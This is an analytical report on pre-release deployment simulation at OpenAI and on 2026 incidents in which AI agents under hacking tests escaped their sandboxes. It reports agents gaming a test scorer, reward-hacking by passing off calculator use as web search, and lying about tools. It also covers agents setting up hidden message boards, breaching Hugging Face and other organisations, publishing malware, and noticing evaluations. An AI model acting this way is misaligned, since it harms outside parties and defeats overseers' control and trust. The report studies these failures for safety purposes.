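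The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details before the analysis. They left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The rates therefore describe only part of ChatGPT's use, and people with something to hide may be more likely to choose a temporary chat.

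OpenAI tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and the other nine include lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task when the model hasn't. GPT-5 Thinking, an earlier model, graded every reply.

### What the researchers committed to in advance

Researchers preregister a study by filing their hypotheses and methods of analysis before they see the results, which stops them from picking whichever analysis looks best afterwards. Williams and colleagues preregistered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4:

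- Their forecasts would be more accurate than assuming that every rate stayed the same as for the previous model.
- Their forecasts would be more accurate than estimates from Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's existing tests, which use real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.
- No new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic.

OpenAI filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and used it to file revised forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so they made the revised forecasts without knowing the outcomes.

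After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in their analysis, both of which had favoured the simulation. A programming error had weakened the estimates from Challenging Prompts, and a copying error had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. For each stage, the table gives the p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the simulation if it were no better than its rival. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

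| Forecasts | Compared with no change | Compared with Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.6425 | 0.1348 |
| 20 April, before seeing outcomes | 0.1989 | 0.0059 |
| After correcting both mistakes | 0.6567 | 0.0469 |

The study provides no evidence that simulation beats a forecast of no change, and only modest evidence that it beats Challenging Prompts. The final p-value for the second comparison is just below 0.05, and Williams and colleagues warn against calling the result confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The only forecasts they filed before release did not clearly beat either alternative.

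The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, which is consistent with the third hypothesis. In 700,000 conversations, a behaviour with a prevalence of 0.00286% would occur 20 times on average and would have a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. But the researchers had to assume that their audit would detect anything that occurred at least ten times.

### Predicting whether misbehaviour will rise or fall

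When deciding on a release, a developer first wants to know whether each misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared simulation with Challenging Prompts on 13 cases in which the real rate of some disallowed content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

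Only four of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4, where the score was four to two. The rest concern GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, for which the researchers made their forecasts retrospectively.

Much of the gap also comes from one category. Challenging Prompts found no extremist content from any of the models, so it forecast no change each time, and the researchers counted this as wrong in all three releases. This is a real weakness of the older tests, because the rate did change. In the other categories, simulation was only slightly better at predicting the direction of change. It was right in nine of ten cases, and Challenging Prompts was right in seven. If small changes count too, simulation was right in 17 of 24 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

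### Predicting how often it will happen

Simulation also estimates the rate of misbehaviour directly, whereas Challenging Prompts needs a formula fitted to earlier releases. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

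The results for individual behaviours varied widely. These are some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
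| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools shows that the method can be useful. The rate more than tripled, and OpenAI could have known this before release, which would be impossible with a forecast that assumes no change.

In many categories, GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2, so forecasting no change worked well and simulation added errors. The simulation's estimate was closer than the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. A developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change, so it can't use this split to decide when to trust the simulation. The split also favours simulation, because the no-change forecast is necessarily wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 for all 11 behaviours in the first group.

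The scoring rule matters as well. The preregistered tests used the score

−[r × ln(p) + (1 − r) × ln(1 − p)]

where p is the forecast and r is the observed rate. Lower scores are better. This is a proper scoring rule, but it gives much more weight to common behaviours. The forecast for extremism was too low by a factor of about 3.5 (1.3 instead of 4.6 per 100,000) and the forecast for fabricated facts by only 2.5, yet the second error cost about 40 times as much. The comparison with no change therefore depended mostly on a few common behaviours. Simulation gained a lot on lying about tools but lost more on fabricated facts and calculator hacking. A developer that worries most about rare, severe behaviours would need a different score.

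### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking is when a model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. For example, it might enter a multiplication into the tool and present this to the user as a search.

The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. According to a passage from OpenAI's research blog, quoted by the forum user Jayjader, it came from a bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools during training. It was therefore a form of reward hacking, and it accounted for most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour in use. Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1's release and found the behaviour. OpenAI could therefore have caught it before launch, but a retrospective test on one fairly common behaviour is little evidence of how well the audit finds rarer ones.

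For GPT-5.4, the researchers already knew about calculator hacking and had a grader for it, but they still underestimated its rate by a factor of 21. They predicted a fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000, and the rate rose to 35.2. Assuming no change would have underestimated it by a factor of about 3.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to openings from its own real conversations. Any gap between this simulation and real use comes from the simulated environment, such as a browser tool that works differently. If the simulation differs from the original forecast, the cause is that GPT-5.4's users wrote different things from the GPT-5.2 users whose conversations the forecast used.

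Suppose the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the simulation with the model's own conversations gives 15, and the real rate is 60. The conversation sample accounts for a factor of 1.5 and the environment for a factor of 4, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 6. The two errors can also cancel. If the real rate were 10, the forecast would match it exactly even though both parts were wrong by a factor of 1.5.

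The largest errors for GPT-5.4, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from the system that served ChatGPT. They have since fixed this. The finding is encouraging because a company can repair its own software more easily than it can predict what users will write.

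The choice of which conversations to sample may matter more in future. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week for a single model than between successive models, although changes to ChatGPT's instructions explain some of this. Williams and colleagues used conversations from a long period and concluded that the most recent ones might have been better.

### Simulating agents that use tools

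Agents are harder to simulate because a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files. If researchers gave an unreleased model access to live systems, it could cause the damage they were trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead used another language model to simulate the tools' responses.

The researchers tested how realistic the simulations were on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. At first, it picked the simulated ending only 11.6% of the time. The researchers next gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The judge then picked the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

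A model can behave differently in a simulated session than in a real one, even if the simulated session looks real to a judge, so the rates of misbehaviour are more relevant. When GPT-5.4 simulated itself, these rates were roughly within the margin of error of the real ones.

The researchers also simulated internal use of GPT-5.5 before its release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, such as ignoring a user's limits on what code it could change. Nearly all of the misaligned behaviour was low-severity. In September 2026, Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* described a later simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, in which Astra produced about half as many high-severity flags as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

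### Whether the model can tell it is a test

Simulations built from real conversations also reduce evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured this awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each transcript and classified it as real use or a test. Monitors also checked the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for remarks about being tested and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how others will oversee or grade it. In their figures below, "scheming" means secretly working against the people in charge of the model.

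| Conversations | Classified as a test | Remarks on being tested | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Tests of ability, such as maths and coding | 98.89% to 100% | 0% | 0.84% to 29.06% |

The copy of GPT-5.2 recognised nearly every traditional test, usually from obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. When it mistook real use for a test, the user was often trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

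Recognising a test when asked is different from noticing it unprompted. GPT-5.2 never remarked on being tested during the ability tests, although its copy identified almost all of them as tests. The 26.80% for scheming comes largely from one set of tests that gave the model an opportunity to sabotage a safety evaluation. The model made no such remarks in eight of the 15 scheming tests.

In these measurements, GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. In a real forecast, a new model continues conversations that an older model began, and it might notice that the earlier replies are not in its own style. The GPT-5.4 results are somewhat reassuring, because the model remarked on being tested in 2.7 of every 100,000 simulated replies, compared with 2.2 of every 100,000 real ones.

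Evaluation awareness has become a bigger obstacle for traditional tests. OpenAI acknowledged in March 2026 that evaluation awareness had already influenced the results of some alignment tests. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, cited it as a reason it could not properly assess the alignment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In September 2026 the news outlet Transformer reported that GPT-6 Astra remarked much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol that it was being tested, and that Apollo therefore doubted the value of its own Astra tests.

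OpenAI also found that Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's, which could weaken deployment simulation. Graders need the chain of thought to detect some misbehaviour, such as stating something as fact after reasoning that it is false. If models stop writing such reasoning down, graders will miss this misbehaviour in both the forecast and the count after release. Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers behind deployment simulation, has said he is "deeply worried" by the trend, according to Transformer.

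### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Only OpenAI has ChatGPT's private conversations, but outsiders can run a simulation with public ones. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built WildChat, a public collection of one million conversations, by giving people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to collect their chats. Williams and colleagues had three newer models write fresh replies in 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with real use.

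Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. They were right about which of two models would do better in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for a coin toss. That is surprisingly good for conversations two to three years old, but too unreliable to settle a close comparison.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models. 95% of the estimates from WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the real rates. WildChat also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to real use. But errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely connected to agents, such as lying about tools. About two thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

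Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. Withholding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, and the error grew most for concealed uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the judge. They warned that this judge might favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model, so the agreement does little to rule out a shared bias. The ranking's close match with one from Petri, a testing tool developed by Anthropic, is better evidence against such a bias.

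OpenAI could measure the error in its WildChat estimates because it knew the real rates. An outsider who uses WildChat to test another company's model has no real rates to compare the estimates with. Williams and colleagues also do not know whether old ChatGPT conversations predict the behaviour of other companies' models as well as they predict that of OpenAI's.

### Failures too rare to appear

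A simulation can find only failures that occur in its sample. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in a sample of 1 million is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

About nine in ten such simulations would contain no sign of the failure. By the rule of three, researchers would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They would need 100 million for it to occur ten times on average, the number at which the researchers assumed they would notice a new behaviour in their audit.

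OpenAI says the rarest failures its experiments could measure in practice occur in about one in 200,000 messages. If a model wrote a billion replies a week, a slightly rarer failure could occur nearly 5,000 times a week and the simulation could not measure it. Williams and colleagues suggest that rare-event estimators could extend the method. But neither these estimators nor a larger sample would reveal a failure that depends on a new feature, because the old conversations contain no requests to use it.

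### What a scored forecast teaches

Suppose OpenAI had set a release limit for GPT-5.4 of 60 harassing replies per 100,000. The model would have passed on its forecast rate of 36.5, but its real rate of 63.4 was over the limit. A company that recorded only pass or fail would learn only that its test had been wrong once.

OpenAI's harassment forecasts were too low for all three models. The real rates were 1.8 times the forecast for GPT-5.1, 1.9 times for GPT-5.2 and 1.7 times for GPT-5.4. Raising the GPT-5.4 forecast by the average error for the two earlier models would have given about 68 per 100,000, which is above the limit and much closer to the real rate of 63.4. No single factor would have corrected the forecasts for sexual content, where the real rates were 0.8, 2.3 and 1.2 times the forecasts. Three releases are a short record, but a company can add to it by measuring ordinary misbehaviour,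 without waiting for a disaster.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses a related correction, comparing a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with one of GPT-5.5 so that errors common to both largely cancel. OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that disallowed mental health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It found no other significant changes and judged the increase small enough to release the model. Its significance test allowed a 10% chance of a false alarm in each category, so about one category in ten would appear to change even if none had.

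OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations and compared the result with real use. It can run this check before releasing the next model. The simulated environment introduced a median error of a factor of 1.2.

OpenAI did not score the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation so much that it could not compare the old estimates with the new measurements. It promised to make such checks a priority in future. OpenAI had good reason to improve a simulation it had called experimental, but it lost the chance to check its forecasts against a whole release. It could avoid this by keeping the old graders running until they have scored the old forecasts.

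A forecast of misbehaviour cannot be scored if it leads a company to retrain or block the model, because nobody then sees how the original version would have behaved in use (the problem of selective labels). OpenAI has said that simulations have already informed its safeguards and release decisions. As a company acts on more of its forecasts of serious misbehaviour, its record will increasingly consist of forecasts that looked acceptable.

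### What the graders cannot show

The same grader labels both the simulated and the real replies, so a forecast can match the measured rate even if the grader is inaccurate. Suppose 40 in every 100,000 replies in both sets are harassing and the grader misses half of them. The forecast and the measured rate would both be 20 in 100,000, and the forecast would be scored as perfect even though the true rate is twice as high.

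False alarms can do the same. A grader that wrongly flags one acceptable reply in 10,000 adds about 10 per 100,000 to both figures, which is more than the whole measured rate of self-harm violations for GPT-5.4 (3.7 per 100,000). OpenAI validated its graders for earlier system cards but warns that their labels may be imprecise for uncommon behaviours.

Even a perfect grader would count cases of misbehaviour without measuring how much harm each one caused. A mild insult and a credible threat each count as one case of harassment. OpenAI forecast that ChatGPT would encourage emotional reliance slightly less often in GPT-5.4 than in GPT-5.2, but the rate rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000 replies. Checking the forecast revealed that error, but it can't show how many users became dependent on ChatGPT or whether they were worse off a few months later.

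## The 2026 intrusions by models under test

OpenAI gives unreleased agents imitation tools when it simulates a release, because agents with real tools could cause the damage the company is trying to forecast. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic caused this kind of damage during tests of their hacking ability. In these tests, developers instruct a model to break into a practice target. They switch off the filters that block hacking in their released products, to see what the model could do without them, and rely on a sealed test environment to keep it away from real computers. Several times, the environment had an open connection or the models found a way out, and the models entered the systems of organisations unrelated to the test.

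Both companies had kept transcripts of what their models did, so they had the evidence from the start, but they took between nine days and about seven months to notice it.

### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym at OpenAI broke into production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to suspicious activity by its own agents. OpenAI linked this activity to the Hugging Face incident on 20 July and told the public on 21 July.

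According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the alert came from an intrusion separate from the one at Hugging Face, in which agents were gaining control of some of OpenAI's own research computers. Responders then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company about them, and Hugging Face recognised two from its own investigation. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, OpenAI might have learned of its role later, from Hugging Face, which had already found an OpenAI address.

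OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a shared software service as an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the same service as a message board during ExploitGym. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' traffic brought the service down, and responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, fixed the vulnerability and let hacking tests resume on 7 July. By the next day, agents had set up a new message board and were back on the internet.

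Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several signs. Staff saw the sign in at least two cases. But the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know how significant the message board was, so they treated the problem as a software flaw and repaired it. The models that had found the flaw kept searching for a way out and found another one. The outage resembles the near misses that Dillon and Tinsley studied, because OpenAI knew of no harm to outsiders and the repair seemed to have worked.

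These signs look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. A company that runs millions of agent sessions presumably gets many alerts, and OpenAI does not say how many similar ones came from harmless runs. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell how many harmless runs a stricter rule would also have stopped.

### What the agents wanted

OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had much more evidence, including its security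 logs and the models' training records. Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its servers, but presumably not what they wrote to each other.

Accounts of the agents' motives differ. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face concluded the agents were searching its datasets for answers to the test, and quotes an employee as saying that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things". OpenAI's technical report similarly describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR and Redwood concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

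METR's explanation accounts for why the agents kept going after they had worked out, within hours of setting up the board, how to produce the correct answer to any task. They believed, wrongly, that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the answer honestly, and they wanted to fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter summary published with the company's technical report, largely agrees. It calls looking up solutions a primary driver, but adds that in many cases agents went on attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right answer, which they would not have done if they had wanted only the answer.

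Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, reports in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the most common aim in the agents' reasoning was to learn about the scorer. Other agents wanted solutions to particular tasks, or credentials that the group could share. The investigators found that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although many tried to deceive the scorer. Some agents read the board and refused to take part.

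The remedy depends on why agents intrude. If they do it to get answers, a developer can keep the answers out of reach. That would have done nothing here, and telling the agents how OpenAI would score them might have helped more.

Nearly all the transcripts METR and Redwood had date from 7 July or later, and they had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their remit excluded the incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes, so only OpenAI has examined why it did not act on the warnings. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text, though the investigators say no redaction affected their conclusions except where they note it. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’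 behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as US transport accident investigators.

### Seven hundred agents, one event

A detailed study can find patterns inside a single event, as March and colleagues recommended. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. They make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

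(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

This is good evidence that agents looked for help when they were stuck, but weaker evidence that removing the unsolved tasks would have prevented the attack. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer also joined the board more often, and hard tasks tend to use up more reasoning, so the effect of being stuck is hard to distinguish from the effect of reasoning for longer. OpenAI could separate the two by rerunning the test in a properly sealed environment with and without the unsolved tasks.

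The study provides much less evidence about how likely such an attack is. The 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, but that share is a poor estimate of the rate because the agents did not decide independently. Most of the attackers found a board that another agent had set up and copied what they read there, and without a board they might never have attacked anyone. For estimating a rate, 700 attackers are closer to one observation than to 700, just as 20 wordings of one scenario are not 20 separate tests.

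Transcripts of the attack also can't show where the behaviour came from. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators need to be able to search the training data for similar behaviour and, ideally, remove parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changes. In its own search, OpenAI found that related cheating had become more common during training, which is consistent with a cause in training but does not prove one.

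### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI locked away the model behind most of the attack, paused reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also began rebuilding its test environments so that agents could not reach the internet through a single compromised service. New training rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping.

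Before July, OpenAI already monitored the chain of thought in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in the evaluations where the attack took place. It now requires this monitoring for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After an alert on 27 June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under a new rule, responders who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

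OpenAI ran its new monitoring on the old transcripts and found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch other attacks, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at spotting this behaviour, and the next attack may look different. The result also doesn't include a false-alarm rate. If most alerts are false, staff will find it hard to keep responding within the required 30 minutes.

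In a separate experiment, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked outside infrastructure during ExploitGym, both with the basic instructions it uses for research models and with the instructions and software of its released products. In preliminary results, the model attacked less than a hundredth as often in the product setup. This suggests that customers face a much lower risk than the July incident implies. The result is less useful to OpenAI's testers, who deliberately remove some protections to find out what a model can do.

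### The September incident and the second pause

OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. On 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed an internet restriction and sent a query to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September, the company had announced a broader pause covering training, evaluation and other tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), linked the pause instead to incidents over the summer, when agents probed US government websites. It also reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

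A new incident so soon after the August reforms could reflect better detection rather than a failure to learn. Suppose agents escape ten times a month and a company notices 10% of the escapes, so it records one. If it then cuts the escapes to five a month and improves its monitoring until it notices 80% of them, it records four. Late disclosures distort the count further. The probing of government sites happened in the summer but became news in September.

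How long an escape lasts and how far it gets are more informative than the number of escapes. In the spring and summer, OpenAI discovered what its agents had done about eight weeks after the message board was first seen, and by then the agents had broken into another company. In September, OpenAI stopped the run and reported the incident within five days, and the reported contact was one query to a chatbot. This suggests that detection and response have improved, though it compares only two cases.

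OpenAI still failed to prevent an agent from escaping during the September run. It had said in August that research would resume under its new network controls, so the agent probably got past them. OpenAI seems to have made more progress in noticing and stopping escapes than in preventing them.

OpenAI's next release decision is also mixed evidence. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. If the report is correct, a safety evaluation found the behaviour and changed a decision before customers had the model, as such evaluations are meant to do. But OpenAI's new training had not removed the behaviour, and because the model was not released, OpenAI cannot learn how often it would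 have exceeded its scope when customers used it.

### Anthropic searches its records

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, in which Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that had built the tests, had left a connection open. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

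In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to review, Anthropic found another set of runs that had had internet access. A scan of these runs revealed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed it in a long assessment in September.

| Intrusion | When it happened | When the company found it | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
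| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | A security alert about OpenAI's own systems |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | April | 24 July | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | Collecting transcripts for METR |

Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for longer partly because each run involved one model working alone, and none brought down a service that Anthropic's staff depended on.

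### What a missed case says about a search

Anthropic's first search found three of the four incidents now known, or 75%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share of incidents the search would detect runs from about 19% to 99%. These figures are probably too high, because the total of four excludes any incidents that every search missed.

The reason for the miss is more useful than the percentage. A search can overlook a case by leaving out its transcript, or by including the transcript and not recognising what happened in it:

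sensitivity = share of cases covered × share of covered cases recognised

In July, Anthropic relied on an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts, but the search left out the set that contained the January incident. As far as anyone knows, the agent identified every incident in the transcripts it searched, so reading those transcripts more carefully would not have helped.

Anthropic then searched far more transcripts, roughly 481 million, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 1.9%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

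Ecologists can estimate the size of an animal population from two independent searches. If the searches find a and b animals, with c in common, the estimated total is a × b / c. For Anthropic's two searches, the formula gives 3 × 4 / 3 = 4 incidents, the same number already found. This estimate is unreliable because the searches were not independent. The people who designed the second search already knew about all four incidents, and both searches relied on AI models to read transcripts. If such models classify some kind of intrusion as harmless, both searches would have missed it, and the estimate would still be 4.

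Reading a random sample of the remaining transcripts by hand would hardly help, for the same reason as with ChatGPT users in crisis. Even if reviewers read 10,000 transcripts and found no intrusions, the 472 million that the first stage did not pass on could still contain about 140,000.

Seeded cases are a better check. Anthropic could hide 60 invented intrusions among the transcripts, without telling the people who run the search, and count how many it finds. If it found all 60, the share missed would be at most 5% by the rule of three. If the first stage forwarded 54 to Claude and Claude recognised 45, the sensitivity would be about 75%, with a range of roughly 62% to 85%, and Anthropic would know that it had lost six cases at the first stage and nine at the second. The four known incidents served as a very small test of this kind, but a search with a sensitivity of 47% would still find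 all four about 5% of the time.

The result holds only for intrusions that resemble the seeds. People who write seeds will be tempted to copy the known incidents, so they should also include less obvious cases, such as a model that never mentions the internet or one that insists everything around it is simulated.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around the model. Two of the three models had written in their reasoning that the real systems were part of a simulation, and Anthropic treated these statements as sincere. It found it somewhat reassuring that the newest of the three, an internal research model, had stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real, but warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

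On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5, one of the same three models, had also taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's hacking tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so an accidental connection could not explain these actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, identified two alignment failures in addition to the operational one. The models engaged in motivated reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic does not say whether the institute's report influenced its thinking.

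By September, Anthropic had stopped treating the models' statements as proof of what they believed. It restarted each model from points within its original transcript, sometimes after changing the evidence. In the most worrying case, Mythos 5 had written that its surroundings were simulated while publishing malicious software, which ran on 15 real systems. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to be from real systems, whereas the original had clearly done so about 1% of the time. At one decision point, the model said the target might be real in about 11% of replays, rising to 88% with stronger evidence, but it went ahead about as often. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached the public internet reliably stopped it from publishing the software there.

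The replays also undermined an apparent sign of progress from July. When Anthropic restarted the internal research model from the point where it had recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. In July, Anthropic had seen only the one run in which the model stopped, and had tentatively attributed this to progress between models.

Claude Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It identified the target company as real but acted as if it had permission. Evidence that the company was real did not change its behaviour. A notice forbidding access cut the rate at which it acted against the company from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit instruction from the user cut it to zero.

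These experiments are much better evidence than the models' own accounts, because Anthropic could change one thing at a time. But they are limited because another model simulated the replies from outside systems, and each replay began after the original model had already begun its course of action. Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity for signs that they privately doubted what they wrote, and considers the results only weakly suggestive. It looked for a cause in training but found no single one. Accounts of the OpenAI agents' motives deserve similar caution, because they rely heavily on what the agents wrote.

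Anthropic's investigation produced a remedy that it could test. Two of the four incidents began after the model's target had become unreachable, which left the model with an impossible task, much like the stuck OpenAI agents. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a software fault prevented it. When Anthropic gave the internal research model a working way to quit, it abandoned the task within four turns in every replay that began when it found its target gone. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm that each challenge is solvable, to check before every test that the environment is sealed, and to tell the model which systems it may attack.

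Anthropic has also made versions of these scenarios a standard part of its testing before release. In 150 simulated runs built around an impossible task, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time. The rate was 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5. The two newer models took such actions only after correctly concluding that they were in a simulation, so Anthropic can't tell how often they would do so on real systems.

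### Whether Anthropic would have noticed by itself

Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, disputed Anthropic's description of its July search as proactive in a letter to the company on 2 September. He pointed out that the search began two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and wrote that nothing in Anthropic's reply to an earlier letter suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He also asked whether the three incidents were the only ones, whether anyone had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July, and whose job it was to check.

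Anthropic answered part of this in its September assessment, which disclosed the fourth incident and the results of the replays. Anthropic also released the Mythos 5 transcript. Its only statement in July about unusual traffic had been that neither it nor Irregular had known about the open connection.

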